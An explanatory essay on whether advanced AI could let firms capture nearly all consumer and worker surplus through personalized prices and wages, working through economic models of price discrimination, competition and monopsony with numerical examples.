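# Would highly capable AI let firms charge each person the most they would pay and pay each worker the least they would accept?

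## What surplus is and what a firm would need to take all of it

Surplus is the gain that each side makes from a trade. In *AI is helping businesses learn what customers will pay*, Dodd and Bathula (2026) give the example of a person who would work for $24 an hour but gets the going rate of $30. The same person would pay $20 for an item but buys it at the advertised price of $14. Neither the employer nor the shop knows what the person would have accepted or paid.

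The $24 is the person's reservation wage, the least they would accept for that job. The $20 is their reservation price, the most they would pay for that item, which many economists call willingness to pay. The person's surplus is the difference between each limit and the actual wage or price, which is $6 an hour at work and $6 at the shop. Each dollar the employer takes off the wage or the shop adds to the price moves from the person to the firm, but only up to the limit. If the employer offers $23 an hour or the shop charges $21, the person refuses and the firm loses its own gain too.

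Suppose the item costs the shop $8, and an hour of the person's work adds $36 to the employer's revenue. Each trade then creates a gain of $12, and the firm gets half of it. The share of surplus captured is the firm's gain divided by all the gains that trade could produce, so it is 50% in both markets. It would be 100% at a price of $20 or a wage of $24, which economists call perfect discrimination. "Near-perfect" discrimination means a share close to 100%. A firm can raise its profits considerably with better pricing and still capture a share far below 100%.

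The phrase "could produce" matters because a uniform price (one price for all buyers) prevents some worthwhile trades. Add a second shopper, who would pay only $11. She doesn't buy at $14, so the $3 gain from selling her an item that costs the shop $8 is lost. The possible gains now total $15. The shop captures $6 (40%), the first shopper keeps $6 (40%), and nobody gets the remaining $3 (20%). A shop that knew both limits could charge one shopper $20 and the other $11, sell to both, and take the full $15. *Price Discrimination* (Varian, 1987), a survey of the economic literature, proves more generally that a perfectly discriminating monopolist produces an efficient quantity, one that leaves no mutually beneficial trade undone. The buyers, however, end up no better off than if they had bought nothing.

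### Three degrees of price discrimination

In economics, price discrimination means price differences that costs do not explain. Varian gives George Stigler's example of a book that sells for $15 in hardcover and $5 in paperback, where the cost of the binding is too small to account for the gap. The definition excludes many prices that vary from person to person because costs do, as when an insurer charges a risky driver more because it expects larger claims. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, call this risk-based pricing and distinguish it from value-based pricing, which depends on what the customer seems willing to pay.

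In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou divided price discrimination into three degrees, and economists still use his labels. Under first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination, every buyer pays exactly their reservation price. The closest everyday practice is haggling. Varian notes that sellers still haggle over goods as different as refrigerators and aircraft, and he interprets this as an attempt to find each customer's limit. When a customer buys several units, the seller can charge the most they would pay in two ways. If someone would pay $5 for a first coffee and $3 more for a second, the seller can charge $5 and then $3, or sell the coffees only as a pair for $8. Either way the customer pays $8 and gains nothing, and Varian shows that this equivalence holds quite generally.

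In second-degree price discrimination, the seller offers everyone the same options at the same prices and lets buyers choose among them. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives the example of cinema popcorn, which often costs less per gram in a larger box. The cinema needs no information about each buyer to price this way. In third-degree price discrimination, the seller sets different prices for groups it can tell apart, as with a student discount. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare complains that Pigou's numbering is out of order, because the seller knows everything about the customer in the first degree, nothing in the second and something in the third.

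A price that an algorithm computes for one person from that person's data looks like the first degree. Strictly, it belongs to the third. The seller does not see the reservation price. It sees features such as location, device and past purchases, and it estimates how likely a person with those features is to buy at each possible price. It then picks the price *p* that makes the following as large as possible:

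(*p* − cost) × (probability that a person with these features buys at *p*)

Two people with identical features get the same price, even if one would have paid twice as much, so they form a group, however small. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019) similarly describes the output of such machine learning as a probability distribution over what a buyer might pay, and so a noisy signal of the true amount.

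Better predictions reduce the noise in a firm's estimates and let it take more of the surplus. If the shop with the $8 cost can predict only that a shopper's limit lies between $16 and $24, with every value equally likely, its most profitable price is $16. Anything higher loses too many sales, so the shop earns $8 out of an average possible gain of $12, or 67%. If a better model narrows the range to between $19 and $21, the best price is $19 and the share rises to 92%. The shop still doesn't know anyone's exact limit and still prices at the low end of its estimate, but it earns almost as much as it would with perfect discrimination.

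Whether real data would narrow the range that much depends on the market. *An Empirical Analysis of Optimal Nonlinear Pricing in Business-to-Business Markets* (2023) estimates that one seller would raise its annual profit by only 8.1%, from $17.54 million to $18.96 million, if it replaced a single schedule of quantity prices with a separate schedule for each of seven groups of business customers. According to the study, group pricing may earn nearly as much as first-degree price discrimination where observable traits predict purchasing power well.

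### Personalized prices and dynamic prices

A personalized price is a price or discount that a firm sets for one person using data about that person. Critics prefer the term "surveillance pricing". *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, uses the term for prices that firms target at individuals or customer segments using private information. A firm can personalize prices without changing its posted price. Dodd and Bathula note that a retailer can send a discount to someone who seems about to leave and withhold it from someone who will probably buy anyway.

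Dynamic pricing is a different practice. A dynamic price changes with time, place, supply and demand, but at any given moment it can be the same for everyone. An airline that raises its fares as a flight fills up is pricing dynamically. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe why customers find the two practices hard to tell apart. Someone who looks up a fare and comes back later may find it higher because the plane has filled up or the departure date is closer, or because the airline recorded the earlier visit and inferred a serious buyer. Neither the customer nor a researcher who looks at only one screen can tell the cause from the increase alone.

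The same distinction applies to pay. A delivery company that pays every courier more during a rainstorm is using dynamic pay. If it offers one courier less than another for the same trip because the first has a record of accepting low offers, it is using personalized pay, which critics also call algorithmic wage discrimination or surveillance wages. Perfect discrimination in a labor market would mean paying each worker exactly their reservation wage.

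### The four conditions

Varian lists three requirements for any price discrimination: some market power, a way to sort customers, and a way to prevent resale. Perfect discrimination has four stricter conditions. The firm must know each person's reservation price or wage, not just a group average. It must also face little competition, stop people from reselling what they bought or sharing the offers they received, and be able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. AI affects these four conditions to very different degrees.

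AI could change firms' knowledge of their customers most. Gonzaga (2018), in *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era*, a background note for the OECD, already judged that firms' ability to measure what customers would pay had grown more than any other precondition for price discrimination. Firms once relied mainly on what customers told them, such as an age or an address. They now also record behavior, such as searches and past purchases, and infer from it things the customer never disclosed, such as income or loyalty. But nobody's reservation price appears in the data. A firm sees only whether a person bought at the price offered. If a customer buys at $14 and refuses at $22, the firm learns only that their limit is at least $14 and less than $22.

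A seller can estimate the most a customer would pay by testing prices. If a customer buys the same item every week and the seller knows only that the limit is between $0 and $40, the seller can offer $20, then $30 if the customer buys or $10 if not, and keep halving the remaining range. After five offers the range is $1.25 wide. Software can run such tests on millions of people at once, at almost no cost per test. Real customers are harder to test because their limits shift with need and income, they buy many things only once, and anyone who suspects a test has a reason to refuse a price they would really have paid. Firms can partly address these problems by trying different prices on similar people and learning the general pattern, but they are then estimating a person's limit from a group again, with the error that involves.

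The firm also does most of the learning. Dodd and Bathula point out that a worker considering whether to reject $24 cannot easily find out whether refusing would bring an offer of $28, while the firm watches thousands of such decisions. They add that there is no strong evidence that major companies already know everyone's exact limit.

A firm that knows a person's limit may still not be able to get it if that person can bargain. A shopper who expects a second offer of $17 will refuse $20, whatever their true limit. Varian gives two reasons why take-it-or-leave-it offers are fairly rare in negotiations. The first is that the threat to walk away is not credible, because a seller whose offer has just failed usually does better by making another. The second is incomplete information, since a seller who is unsure of the limit has to weigh a higher price against the risk of losing the sale. AI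 could help with both. An app can show each person a separate price, with no clerk to argue with, and a company can program its software never to improve a rejected offer. It is less clear that the company would keep that rule, because it would still be tempted to win back lost sales. For example, when retailers send coupons to customers who abandon full carts, customers learn to abandon carts to get a discount.

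A firm could instead use AI to haggle. Varian counts the cost of haggling as a drawback, but an automated negotiator would lower that cost enough to make individual bargaining worthwhile even for a pair of shoes or a single delivery. How much the firm would gain depends on whom it is bargaining with and whether that person has their own AI agent (a system that searches or negotiates on someone's behalf).

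How easily customers can resell or share a purchase depends more on the product than on the technology. If the shopper who would pay only $11 can buy at that price and resell the item for $15, the shop will never get $20 from anyone who knows her. Services are harder to resell, and airlines often make tickets non-transferable. Gonzaga expects resale to be a bigger problem for firms selling durable goods such as clothing and computer equipment. In labor markets, the equivalent would be a worker who gets $30 an hour and pays a colleague $24 to do the job, which employers rarely allow. Workers can still compare pay, and customers can compare screenshots. Someone who learns that a neighbor got better terms may hold out for the same. Better identification of customers makes it harder to pose as somebody else, but AI does not by itself stop people from comparing prices and pay.

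Competition is the condition that AI changes least. If a second shop sells the same item for $14, the first shop gains nothing from knowing that the shopper would have paid $20. The shopper's outside option, the best alternative open to them if they refuse, caps the price at $14. Outside options also put a floor under wages, since a worker with another offer at $29 will not take $24. An employer escapes that floor to the extent that it has monopsony power, meaning it can pay workers less than they add to revenue because few of them would leave over a small pay cut. Hepner, who wants Congress to act against surveillance pricing, agrees with the economists that the practice requires some market power. He adds that data can itself become a source of that power, because a rival without the same records cannot tailor prices as precisely. AI might therefore weaken competition indirectly, if a few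 firms ended up with the best data and models.

Competition may not lower prices as far as textbook theory predicts. Gonzaga describes a 2015 experiment by Vulkan and Shem-Tov in which about 250 volunteers played competing sellers who knew exactly the most that each of six fictional customers would pay. The volunteers charged about 64% of each customer's limit, whether they faced one competitor or three. That is less than perfect price discrimination would take, but more than the near-cost prices that theory predicts when rivals undercut each other. The volunteers came from a UK university's laboratory pool and played for Amazon vouchers, so the figure is a poor guide to what professional pricing software would do.

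It is unclear how much larger a share of the surplus firms would capture if they had much better predictions, constant testing and tireless negotiators, while rivals and resale stayed roughly as they are. The answer may differ between prices and pay, and between a supermarket with a competitor across the road and a hospital that is the only employer of nurses in its town.

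## Personalized prices in theory

Economists can work out what better information is worth to a seller by changing the information and holding everything else fixed. In a simple example, a seller has no rivals and five possible buyers, who would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for an item. Each buyer wants one item, nobody can resell or bargain, and the item costs nothing to make. The possible gains from trade therefore add up to $30.

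If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it earns $10 at a price of $10, $16 at $8, $18 at $6, $16 at $4 and $10 at $2, so it charges $6. The $10 buyer keeps a surplus of $4, the $8 buyer keeps $2, and the $6 buyer breaks even. The $4 and $2 buyers don't buy, so the $6 of surplus from selling to them is lost. The seller gets 60% of the possible surplus, buyers get 20%, and the remaining 20% is lost.

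A seller that knew all five reservation prices would charge each person their own and earn $30. Half of the extra $12 comes from charging the $10 and $8 buyers more, and half comes from selling to the two people who previously went without. Those two now have the item, but they have paid all that it is worth to them, so by this measure they are no better off.

Two arguments make the outcome look better for buyers. First, higher profits can bring a product into existence. Suppose the seller must first spend $20 on development. At a uniform price it would earn only $18, so it would not develop the product, but perfect discrimination would cover the cost. In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill gives the example of a doctor who will move to a small town only if she can charge patients different fees. He adds that consumers benefit from the extra availability only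 if the discrimination is less than perfect. Second, some goods have benefits that exceed what people will pay for them. Kallus and Zhou discuss vaccines and bed nets, where a low personalized price can be worthwhile simply because it protects more people.

### How much prediction error costs the seller

In practice a seller has an estimate of each reservation price, with some error. Suppose it knows that a buyer's reservation price lies between *m* − *s* and *m* + *s*, with every value in that range equally likely, and that each unit costs *c*. Here *m* is the estimate and *s* is the largest possible error. If the seller charges a price *p* within the range, the buyer accepts with probability (*m* + *s* − *p*) / 2*s*, so the expected profit is:

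(*p* − *c*) × (*m* + *s* − *p*) / 2*s*

As the price rises, this profit changes at a rate of (*m* + *s* + *c* − 2*p*) / 2*s*. At the bottom of the range, where *p* = *m* − *s*, the rate is (3*s* − (*m* − *c*)) / 2*s*, which is zero or negative whenever 3*s* is no larger than *m* − *c*. The rate only falls as the price goes up. So if the error is at most a third of the average gain from trade, the seller does best to charge *m* − *s*. Everyone already buys at that price, so a lower one would only reduce revenue, and a higher one would lose more in missed sales than it gained.

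At that price the seller always makes the sale and earns *m* − *s* − *c*, out of an average possible gain of *m* − *c*. Its share of the surplus is:

1 − *s* / (*m* − *c*)

The buyer keeps the rest, and nothing is lost. (The shares of 67% and 92% for the shop with the $8 cost follow from this formula.)

In the earlier example with five buyers, say the seller estimates their values at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2, and each estimate can be off by up to 60 cents in either direction. The seller charges $9.40, $7.40, $5.40, $3.40 and $1.40. It earns $27, or 90% of the average possible surplus, and the buyers together keep $3 on average. Because 60 cents is a larger share of a smaller gain, the seller captures 94% of the gain from the $10 buyer but only 70% of the gain from the $2 buyer. If the $20 development cost means the product would not exist without personalized prices, buyers are $3 better off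 with them. If the product would have existed anyway, buyers are $3 worse off than under the uniform price of $6.

To capture most of the gains from trade, a seller needs a prediction error that is small relative to those gains, not just relative to the price. Suppose a seller can predict reservation prices of about $100 to within $5. If the item costs $20, the average gain is $80 and the seller captures 94% of it. If the item costs $85, the average gain is $15 and the share falls to 67%. If it costs $95, a price low enough to keep every buyer would leave no profit, so the seller charges $100, loses half its sales and captures 50%. Software companies, which pay almost nothing to serve one more customer, could therefore come close to perfect price discrimination with predictions that would help a shop reselling goods at a thin margin much less.

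A competitor has a similar effect to a high cost. It caps the price the seller can charge, so the seller has less to gain, but the seller's prediction errors may be as large as before.

The calculation assumes that the seller knows how wrong its estimate might be. If it doesn't, estimating too high loses more profit than estimating too low. The shop with the $8 cost does best to charge $19 when reservation prices lie between $19 and $21. If its estimate is $1 too low, it charges $18 and still captures 83% of the surplus. If its estimate is $1 too high, it charges $20, loses half its sales and captures 50%. Sellers that are unsure of their accuracy therefore have a reason to set lower prices, which leaves more of the surplus with buyers. Real errors also rarely have a sharp limit, so a real seller would probably lose some sales at any price worth charging. It could reduce the error by learning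 from repeated offers, which the next section examines for wages.

### When sorting buyers into groups helps them

Giving the seller more information can help buyers or hurt them. Suppose the seller can only tell which of two groups each of the five belongs to. If the groups are {$10, $8} and {$6, $4, $2}, the seller charges $8 in the first and $4 in the second. Profit rises from $18 to $24, and consumer surplus falls from $6 to $4. If the groups are {$10, $8, $6} and {$4, $2}, the seller still charges the first group $6. In the second group, it earns $4 whether it charges $4 or $2. If it picks $2, all five people buy, profit rises to $22, and consumer surplus rises to $8.

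Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out how surplus can be split when a monopolist selling one product groups its buyers and sets a price for each group. They proved that some grouping achieves any split that meets three conditions. Consumer surplus cannot be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit cannot fall below what the seller earns at a uniform price, because the seller can always ignore the groups. Consumer surplus and profit together cannot exceed the total gains from trade.

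On a graph with consumer surplus on one axis and profit on the other, the possible outcomes form a triangle. For the five reservation prices, one corner is perfect discrimination, where the seller gets $30 and buyers get nothing. At the second corner, the seller earns $18, the same as at a uniform price, and buyers get the remaining $12, twice what they get at that price. At the third, the seller also earns $18, but buyers get nothing and $12 is lost because too many people are priced out.

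To reach the corner that is best for consumers, people with the same reservation price have to be in different groups, so the example needs a larger population. Imagine 75 buyers, 15 at each of the five reservation prices. Bergemann and colleagues build groups in proportions that give the following numbers:

| Group | $2 buyers | $4 buyers | $6 buyers | $8 buyers | $10 buyers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
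| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | $2 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | $4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $6 |

In group A the seller earns $54 whether it charges $2 and sells to all 27 people or charges $6 and sells to nine. In group B, a price of $4 and a price of $6 both earn $144. The groups contain just enough people with low reservation prices to make a low price worthwhile, and the people with high reservation prices in the same group get that price too. Everyone buys and nobody pays more than $6. The result doesn't depend on the seller choosing the lower price when two prices earn the same. If one $10 buyer moves from group A to group C, and another from group B to group C, the seller strictly prefers the low prices in A and B, and buyers' total surplus falls by only $6, from $180 to $174.

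A seller that holds the data would not choose these groups, because it would rather have the full $30. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that knows what consumers would pay and gives sellers only the information that helps consumers, perhaps because of pressure from regulators or a long-term business plan. If the company sold the information instead, it would want to sell as much of it as possible. In *Fair Price Discrimination*, Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2023) add that an intermediary like this has to commit to its scheme in advance, and the seller has to know what the scheme is. Even then, buyers would have a reason to hide or misstate what they would pay, since a $10 buyer would much rather be in group A than in group C.

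The gains can also be uneven. Banerjee and colleagues show that some schemes with the highest total consumer surplus leave people who are willing to pay more worse off than people who are willing to pay less. They construct an alternative that balances the distribution better but lowers the total.

Later papers qualify the original result. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, gives counterexamples to a supporting claim that a seller can reproduce any outcome with at most one group for each price, but the triangle itself still holds. For a seller with several products, Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, find that grouping can reliably give consumers the whole gain only when the seller's most profitable choice in each market is to offer just its best product. Bergemann and colleagues note that fewer splits are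 possible when a seller can sort people only by particular traits. The theorem establishes that the effect of data on consumers depends on which information the seller gets. It does not predict that data will help them, because a seller with free choice will choose the most profitable information.

### Two firms that know everything

A rival changes the result much more than a few cents of prediction error does. Suppose a second firm offers the five buyers a version that each values at $2 less and that also costs nothing to make. The second firm will cut its price to zero rather than lose a sale, so the first firm can charge no one more than $2. It earns $10 of the possible $30 even if it knows all five reservation prices, and it would earn the same $10 at a uniform price. To set personalized prices, it needs to know how much more each buyer values its product than the rival's, and here the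 difference is $2 for all five.

Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied firms whose customers differ in this respect. In the simplest version, two firms stand at opposite ends of a line one mile long, and buyers live at even intervals along it. Getting to a firm costs a buyer *t* dollars per mile. Production costs nothing, and everyone wants the product enough to buy it from somebody. The distance can also stand for taste, habit or loyalty to a brand, in which case *t* measures how much buyers mind getting the product they like less. (AI agents that buy for consumers might reduce some of these costs, as a later section discusses.)

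With uniform prices, each firm charges *t* and serves half the market. If it raised its price slightly, it would gain as much from the buyers who stayed as it would lose from those who left. Its profit is *t*/2 if the number of buyers is set to one.

If both firms can now see where each buyer lives, they compete for every buyer separately. Firm B is willing to cut its price to zero for a buyer who lives *x* miles from firm A, where *x* is less than half. Firm A can win the sale only by charging no more than the extra travel cost of going to B, which is *t*(1 − 2*x*). A buyer next door to A pays *t*, a buyer a quarter of a mile away pays half of that, and a buyer near the middle pays almost nothing. The average price is *t*/2, and since each firm still serves half the market, its profit falls to *t*/4.

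Both firms know exactly what everyone would pay, yet no buyer pays more than under a uniform price, and the firms' profits halve. With a uniform price, a firm that wanted to attract its rival's customers had to cut the price for its own loyal customers too, which discouraged price cuts. Personalized prices remove that deterrent for both firms.

Firms may personalize prices even though both would earn more if neither did. With 100 buyers and a travel cost of $4, each firm earns $200 if both charge a uniform price and $100 if both personalize. If only one personalizes, and can respond to the uniform price the other has set, it earns $225 and the other earns $50. Each firm does better by personalizing whatever its rival does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Thisse and Vives found that price discrimination is the only equilibrium in their model, even when firms can commit to a uniform price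 in advance.

That conclusion depends partly on timing. The economist Iñaki Aguirre analyzed a variant in which two firms also choose their locations, and they set prices simultaneously even if only one of them personalizes. In one version, uniform pricing by both firms is also an equilibrium, and a more profitable one. Firms might then avoid personalized prices simply because each expects the other to do the same.

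### When competition fails to protect consumers

In the Thisse and Vives model, buyers are evenly spaced and all of them buy. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) drops both assumptions and allows any number of firms. It treats perfect knowledge of preferences as a limiting case that firms may never reach but are likely to approach as data and AI improve.

If more people live near the middle of the line than at the ends, weak preferences are more common than strong ones. Personalized prices don't change, because each depends only on where that buyer lives. The uniform price drops below *t*, because a firm that raises its price now loses more customers. People at the ends, who strongly prefer one firm, therefore pay more with personalized prices than with a uniform price, while people near the middle pay less. Rhodes and Zhou prove that consumers as a whole still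 gain and firms still lose, provided that everyone buys at the uniform price and strong preferences are not too common.

The result can reverse when some people don't buy at the uniform price. Personalized prices bring these people into the market, which increases total gains from trade, but firms may take more than the whole increase. Rhodes and Zhou give two reasons. When production costs rise, firms that charge a uniform price absorb part of the rise, whereas competing firms with personalized prices pass all of it on to any buyer who values at least two products above cost. Once costs are high enough, some buyers value only one firm's product above its cost, so that firm faces no effective competition for them and can charge the most they would pay.

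Simulations suggest that personalized pricing can hurt consumers even when most of them would buy at a uniform price. With two firms and three common distributions of reservation prices, Rhodes and Zhou find that personalized pricing starts to raise profits once 11% to 18% of consumers don't buy at the uniform price, and starts to reduce total consumer surplus once 18% to 29% don't. Between the two thresholds, both firms and consumers gain. With a fourth distribution, the exponential, consumers lose as soon as anyone doesn't buy. The simulated consumers are hypothetical, so the thresholds in a real market would probably differ. Consumers would probably fare better under personalized pricing for groceries, which almost everyone buys from someone, than for gym memberships or concert tickets.

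More competition helps consumers, but the number of firms needed varies widely. At one level of costs, consumers lose from personalized pricing with six or fewer firms under one distribution, but only with one or two firms under another. If firms can enter freely, Rhodes and Zhou find that personalized pricing leads to the efficient number of them. A new firm earns exactly what it adds to total surplus, because it can charge each buyer the difference in value between its product and their next best option. Consumers then come out ahead in principle, because firms keep entering until profits disappear. This doesn't hold in a market with room for only one firm, where buyers may do better with a uniform price. Rhodes and Zhou add that economies of scale in collecting data could create such a monopoly.

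Consumers can be worst off when only some firms have the data to personalize prices. A firm that knows its customers can use low targeted prices to win people whom a rival would have served better, while keeping prices high for those who strongly prefer its own product. In the simulations with low production costs, where nearly everyone buys, this mixed case leaves consumers with less than they would have if all firms personalized or none did. With high costs, it falls between the two. Rhodes and Zhou conclude that making a data-rich firm share its data or stop personalizing may help consumers. The finding weakens the case for relying on competition to protect consumers, because large platforms usually know far more about shoppers than the small sellers they compete with.

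### Consumers who choose what to reveal

In all these models, firms have the data by assumption. If consumers could decide which firms get it, they might use that choice to make firms compete harder. Rhodes and Zhou describe a 2023 paper by Ali, Lewis and Vasserman in which consumers can make a different privacy choice for each firm. In one equilibrium, people with weak preferences reveal them to every firm, while people with strong preferences reveal them to every firm except their favorite. Every consumer then does better than under uniform pricing.

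On the line with 100 buyers and a $4 travel cost, suppose everyone who would pay more than $2 extra for their nearer firm hides their location from that firm and reveals it to the other. The farther firm knows it is at a disadvantage and offers them its product for free. The nearer firm knows only that each of them would pay an extra $2 to $4. It charges $2 and keeps them all, because it would lose half of them at $3. The remaining buyers, whose preferences are weaker, reveal their location and pay less than $2. The highest price in the market falls from $4 to $2, and each firm's profit is $75, compared with $100 when both firms see every buyer's location.

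This strategy is hard for consumers to carry out. A person's favorite firm is usually the one they already buy from, so it has their purchase history and is the hardest to hide from. The strategy also works only if firms can't buy the missing data from each other or infer it from other information. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman also assume, as Thisse and Vives did, that everyone buys from one of the firms. Still, their model suggests that a consumer can gain by giving data to a competitor, whereas refusing to share data with any firm would also deprive rivals of the information they need to make a better offer.

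### Reservation prices that rest on mistakes

The efficiency argument for personalized pricing assumes that a reservation price measures what a product is worth to the buyer. Bar-Gill disputes this. He describes two people who would get the same benefit from a health club and would each go once a month. One knows this, but the other believes he will go every week, so he is willing to pay more. In another example, a credit card is worth $60 to a consumer. It has a $50 annual fee and a $25 late fee, which she will pay twice. She takes the card because she expects never to be late and thinks it will cost her $50, but it will cost her $100.

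A seller that estimates reservation prices from behavior doesn't need to separate preferences from mistakes. If people with certain features tend to accept a high price, charging them that price is most profitable, even if they accept it by mistake. When buyers overestimate what a product is worth to them, a price equal to that estimate leaves them with a loss.

The effect on efficiency appears once the product costs something to make. Suppose each item costs $5 to make, and the five buyers' true valuations are still $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Only the first three should buy, for a total gain of $9. The table shows the outcomes if all five overestimate the item's value by the same amount.

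| Overestimate | Total gain, uniform price | Total gain, perfect discrimination | Consumer surplus, uniform price | Consumer surplus, perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 | $9 | $2 | $0 |
| $2 | $8 | $8 | −$2 | −$8 |
| $4 | $9 | $5 | −$6 | −$20 |

If buyers make no mistakes, perfect discrimination adds $1 to the total gain because the $6 buyer now gets the item. If buyers overestimate its value by $2, the $4 buyer also gets it. She pays $6 for something that is worth $4 to her and cost $5 to make, and this $1 loss cancels the gain from the $6 buyer. With a $4 overestimate, all five people buy, and the total gain under perfect discrimination is $4 lower than under a uniform price. Mistakes can increase efficiency under a uniform price, as in the last row, because they offset a monopolist's tendency to sell too little.

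How often this matters depends on how common such mistakes are and whether they are overestimates or underestimates. Bar-Gill expects overestimates to be more common because sellers have a strong incentive to encourage them. He points to evidence that people misjudge how often they will use a gym and what they will pay for credit cards, phone plans and mortgages. He also acknowledges that a rival may gain by correcting the mistake, and that people with fixed budgets cannot overspend on everything at once.

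Reservation prices can also understate how much people benefit from a product, because they depend on what people can afford. Someone with little money may be able to pay only $4 for a medicine that would do her far more than $4 worth of good. She is better off if the seller finds her limit and charges her $4 than if it charges everyone $6, which she cannot pay. Bar-Gill notes that if reservation prices mostly track wealth, perfect discrimination could even redistribute from richer to poorer consumers, though this benefit would be smaller if the seller also charged people more for overestimating a product's value.

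## Personalized wages in theory

An employer choosing a wage faces the same problem as the seller with five buyers, with the roles reversed. Suppose the lowest wages five people would accept are $10, $12, $14, $16 and $18 an hour, and each person would add $20 an hour to the employer's revenue. No other employer wants them. If all five worked, the total gain would be $30 an hour.

If the employer has to pay everyone the same, it earns $10 an hour at a wage of $10, $16 at $12, $18 at $14, $16 at $16 and $10 at $18, so it pays $14 and hires three people. The worker who would have accepted $10 gains $4, the one who would have accepted $12 gains $2, and the third gains nothing. The other two turn the job down, so $6 of possible gains is lost.

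An employer that knew all five workers' reservation wages would pay each worker their own reservation wage, hire everyone and make $30. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, splits the extra profit from perfect wage discrimination into two parts: lower pay for people the employer would have hired anyway, and profit on people it would not otherwise have hired. Here each part is $6. Workers' surplus falls from $6 to zero.

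Average pay, however, stays at $14, because the new workers on $16 and $18 offset the pay cuts for the workers now on $10 and $12. Kline shows that average pay is also the same in both cases in any market where the elasticity of labor supply is constant. An economist who tracked only average pay could therefore miss a complete transfer of surplus from workers to the employer. To detect it, she would have to compare the pay of people doing the same job, or find out what each would have accepted.

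### Why hiring one more person raises everyone's pay

The fourth person would work for $16 and would add $20, but the employer that pays a uniform wage does not hire her. It would have to raise everyone's wage to $16, which means $2 more for each of the three people it already employs. Hiring her would therefore cost $16 plus $6, or $22, which is more than she would add. With personalized pay, hiring her would cost $16.

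The labor supply elasticity, written ε, measures how sharply an employer faces this trade-off. It is the percentage change in the labor an employer attracts when it changes the wage by 1%. Let *w* be the wage, *L* the number of workers, and MRP (marginal revenue product) what the last worker adds to revenue. A 1% raise costs the employer 0.01 × *w* × *L* in extra pay for its existing workers. It also attracts 0.01 × ε × *L* new workers, and each brings a profit of MRP − *w*. The employer gains from raising the wage until the cost equals the benefit:

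*w* = ε × (MRP − *w*)

Solving for the wage gives the standard monopsony formula:

*w* = MRP × ε / (1 + ε)

In the example, each $2 increase in the wage attracts one more worker. At $14, a 1% raise is 14 cents, which attracts 0.07 of a worker on average, or 2.33% of the three employed at that wage. So ε is 2.33, and the formula gives a wage of $20 × 0.7 = $14. The markdown, the gap between what a worker adds and what the worker is paid, is $6, or 30% of what the worker adds.

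*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) surveys estimates of the elasticity and finds a median of about 2, which implies a wage equal to two-thirds of what the last worker adds. The elasticity can be low even in a town with many employers, because workers know about only some of the available jobs, need time to find others, and differ in which workplaces they like. Each of these makes them slower to leave after a pay cut.

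A firm's share of the surplus differs from its markdown. If the elasticity is 2 at every wage up to MRP, an employer paying the monopsony wage captures 44% of the possible gains. Workers get 30%, and the other 26% is lost because some people turn down the job. With an elasticity of 4, the markdown is only 20%, but the firm's share is still 41%. In either case, perfect discrimination would more than double the employer's profit. These shares are only illustrative, since a constant elasticity implies that a few people would work for almost nothing, which Kline considers unlikely at most firms.

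The monopsony wage could also explain some labor shortages. At $14 the employer makes $6 on each worker, so it would like to hire more people at that wage but cannot find them. Kline notes that employers have long reported shortages of nurses and teachers, two occupations that economists often cite as examples of monopsony. An employer that discriminated perfectly would have no shortage to report, because it would already have hired everyone it could profitably hire.

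Whether those extra hires benefit the economy depends on what the workers would otherwise be doing. Suppose the fourth worker wants $16 because she already earns that elsewhere, and she adds $22 an hour to her current employer's revenue. Hiring her away at slightly more than $16 is profitable for the new employer but lowers total output by $2 an hour. More generally, Kline notes that economists cannot judge efficiency from markdowns without also knowing how productive workers would be elsewhere.

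Most employers do not set pay this way, and Kline gives several reasons. Outside options are hard to verify because they include commuting time, working conditions and the value of free time. Individual negotiation is costly, unequal pay can damage morale, and equal-pay laws restrict some differences. AI could make estimates and negotiation cheaper, but it would have less effect on norms of fairness, which Caldwell and colleagues suggest may be one reason employers pay a single wage.

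Prediction errors would limit an employer's gains, as they limit a seller's. The employer would have to pay each person a little more than its estimate of the lowest wage they would accept. The errors would reduce its gain by the largest share on workers whose work is worth only slightly more to it than that lowest wage.

### When other employers bid

Suppose a second firm also wants the worker who would accept $10, and she would add $17 an hour there. If both firms bid for her, the second will offer up to $17. The first firm then hires her at about $17 and keeps about $3 of the $20 she adds. She would have accepted $10 with no other job on offer, but the $17 offer raises her reservation wage for the first job to $17. Workers with good alternatives can therefore be paid well even under perfect wage discrimination.

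If the second firm values all five workers at $17, the first firm's best uniform wage is $17. At that wage, it hires four people and makes $12 an hour. Knowing everyone's reservation wage would raise its profit to $14 an hour, because it could also hire the fifth worker at $18 without giving the others a raise. The information is therefore worth $2 an hour, down from $12 when the firm had no rival.

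Competition between employers can make personalized pay better for workers than a uniform wage. In a labor version of the Thisse and Vives model, workers are spread evenly along the mile between two employers, commuting costs them $4 a mile, and each produces $20 of value at either firm. With uniform wages, both firms pay $16. If both firms know where everyone lives, they bid for each worker separately, and pay ranges from $16 for workers next door to an employer to $20 for those in the middle, with an average of $18. As with personalized prices, the result depends on both employers having the data and on everyone taking one of the two jobs.

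Workers also prefer some jobs to others for reasons besides the commute. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) find that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would rather work for. They attribute half of the variation in what the same worker could earn at different firms to features of the job other than pay. If a worker likes the first firm's job $3 an hour better, that firm could pay her as little as $14 an hour and still match an offer of $17 elsewhere. An employer that could infer such preferences would know which workers it could underpay without losing them.

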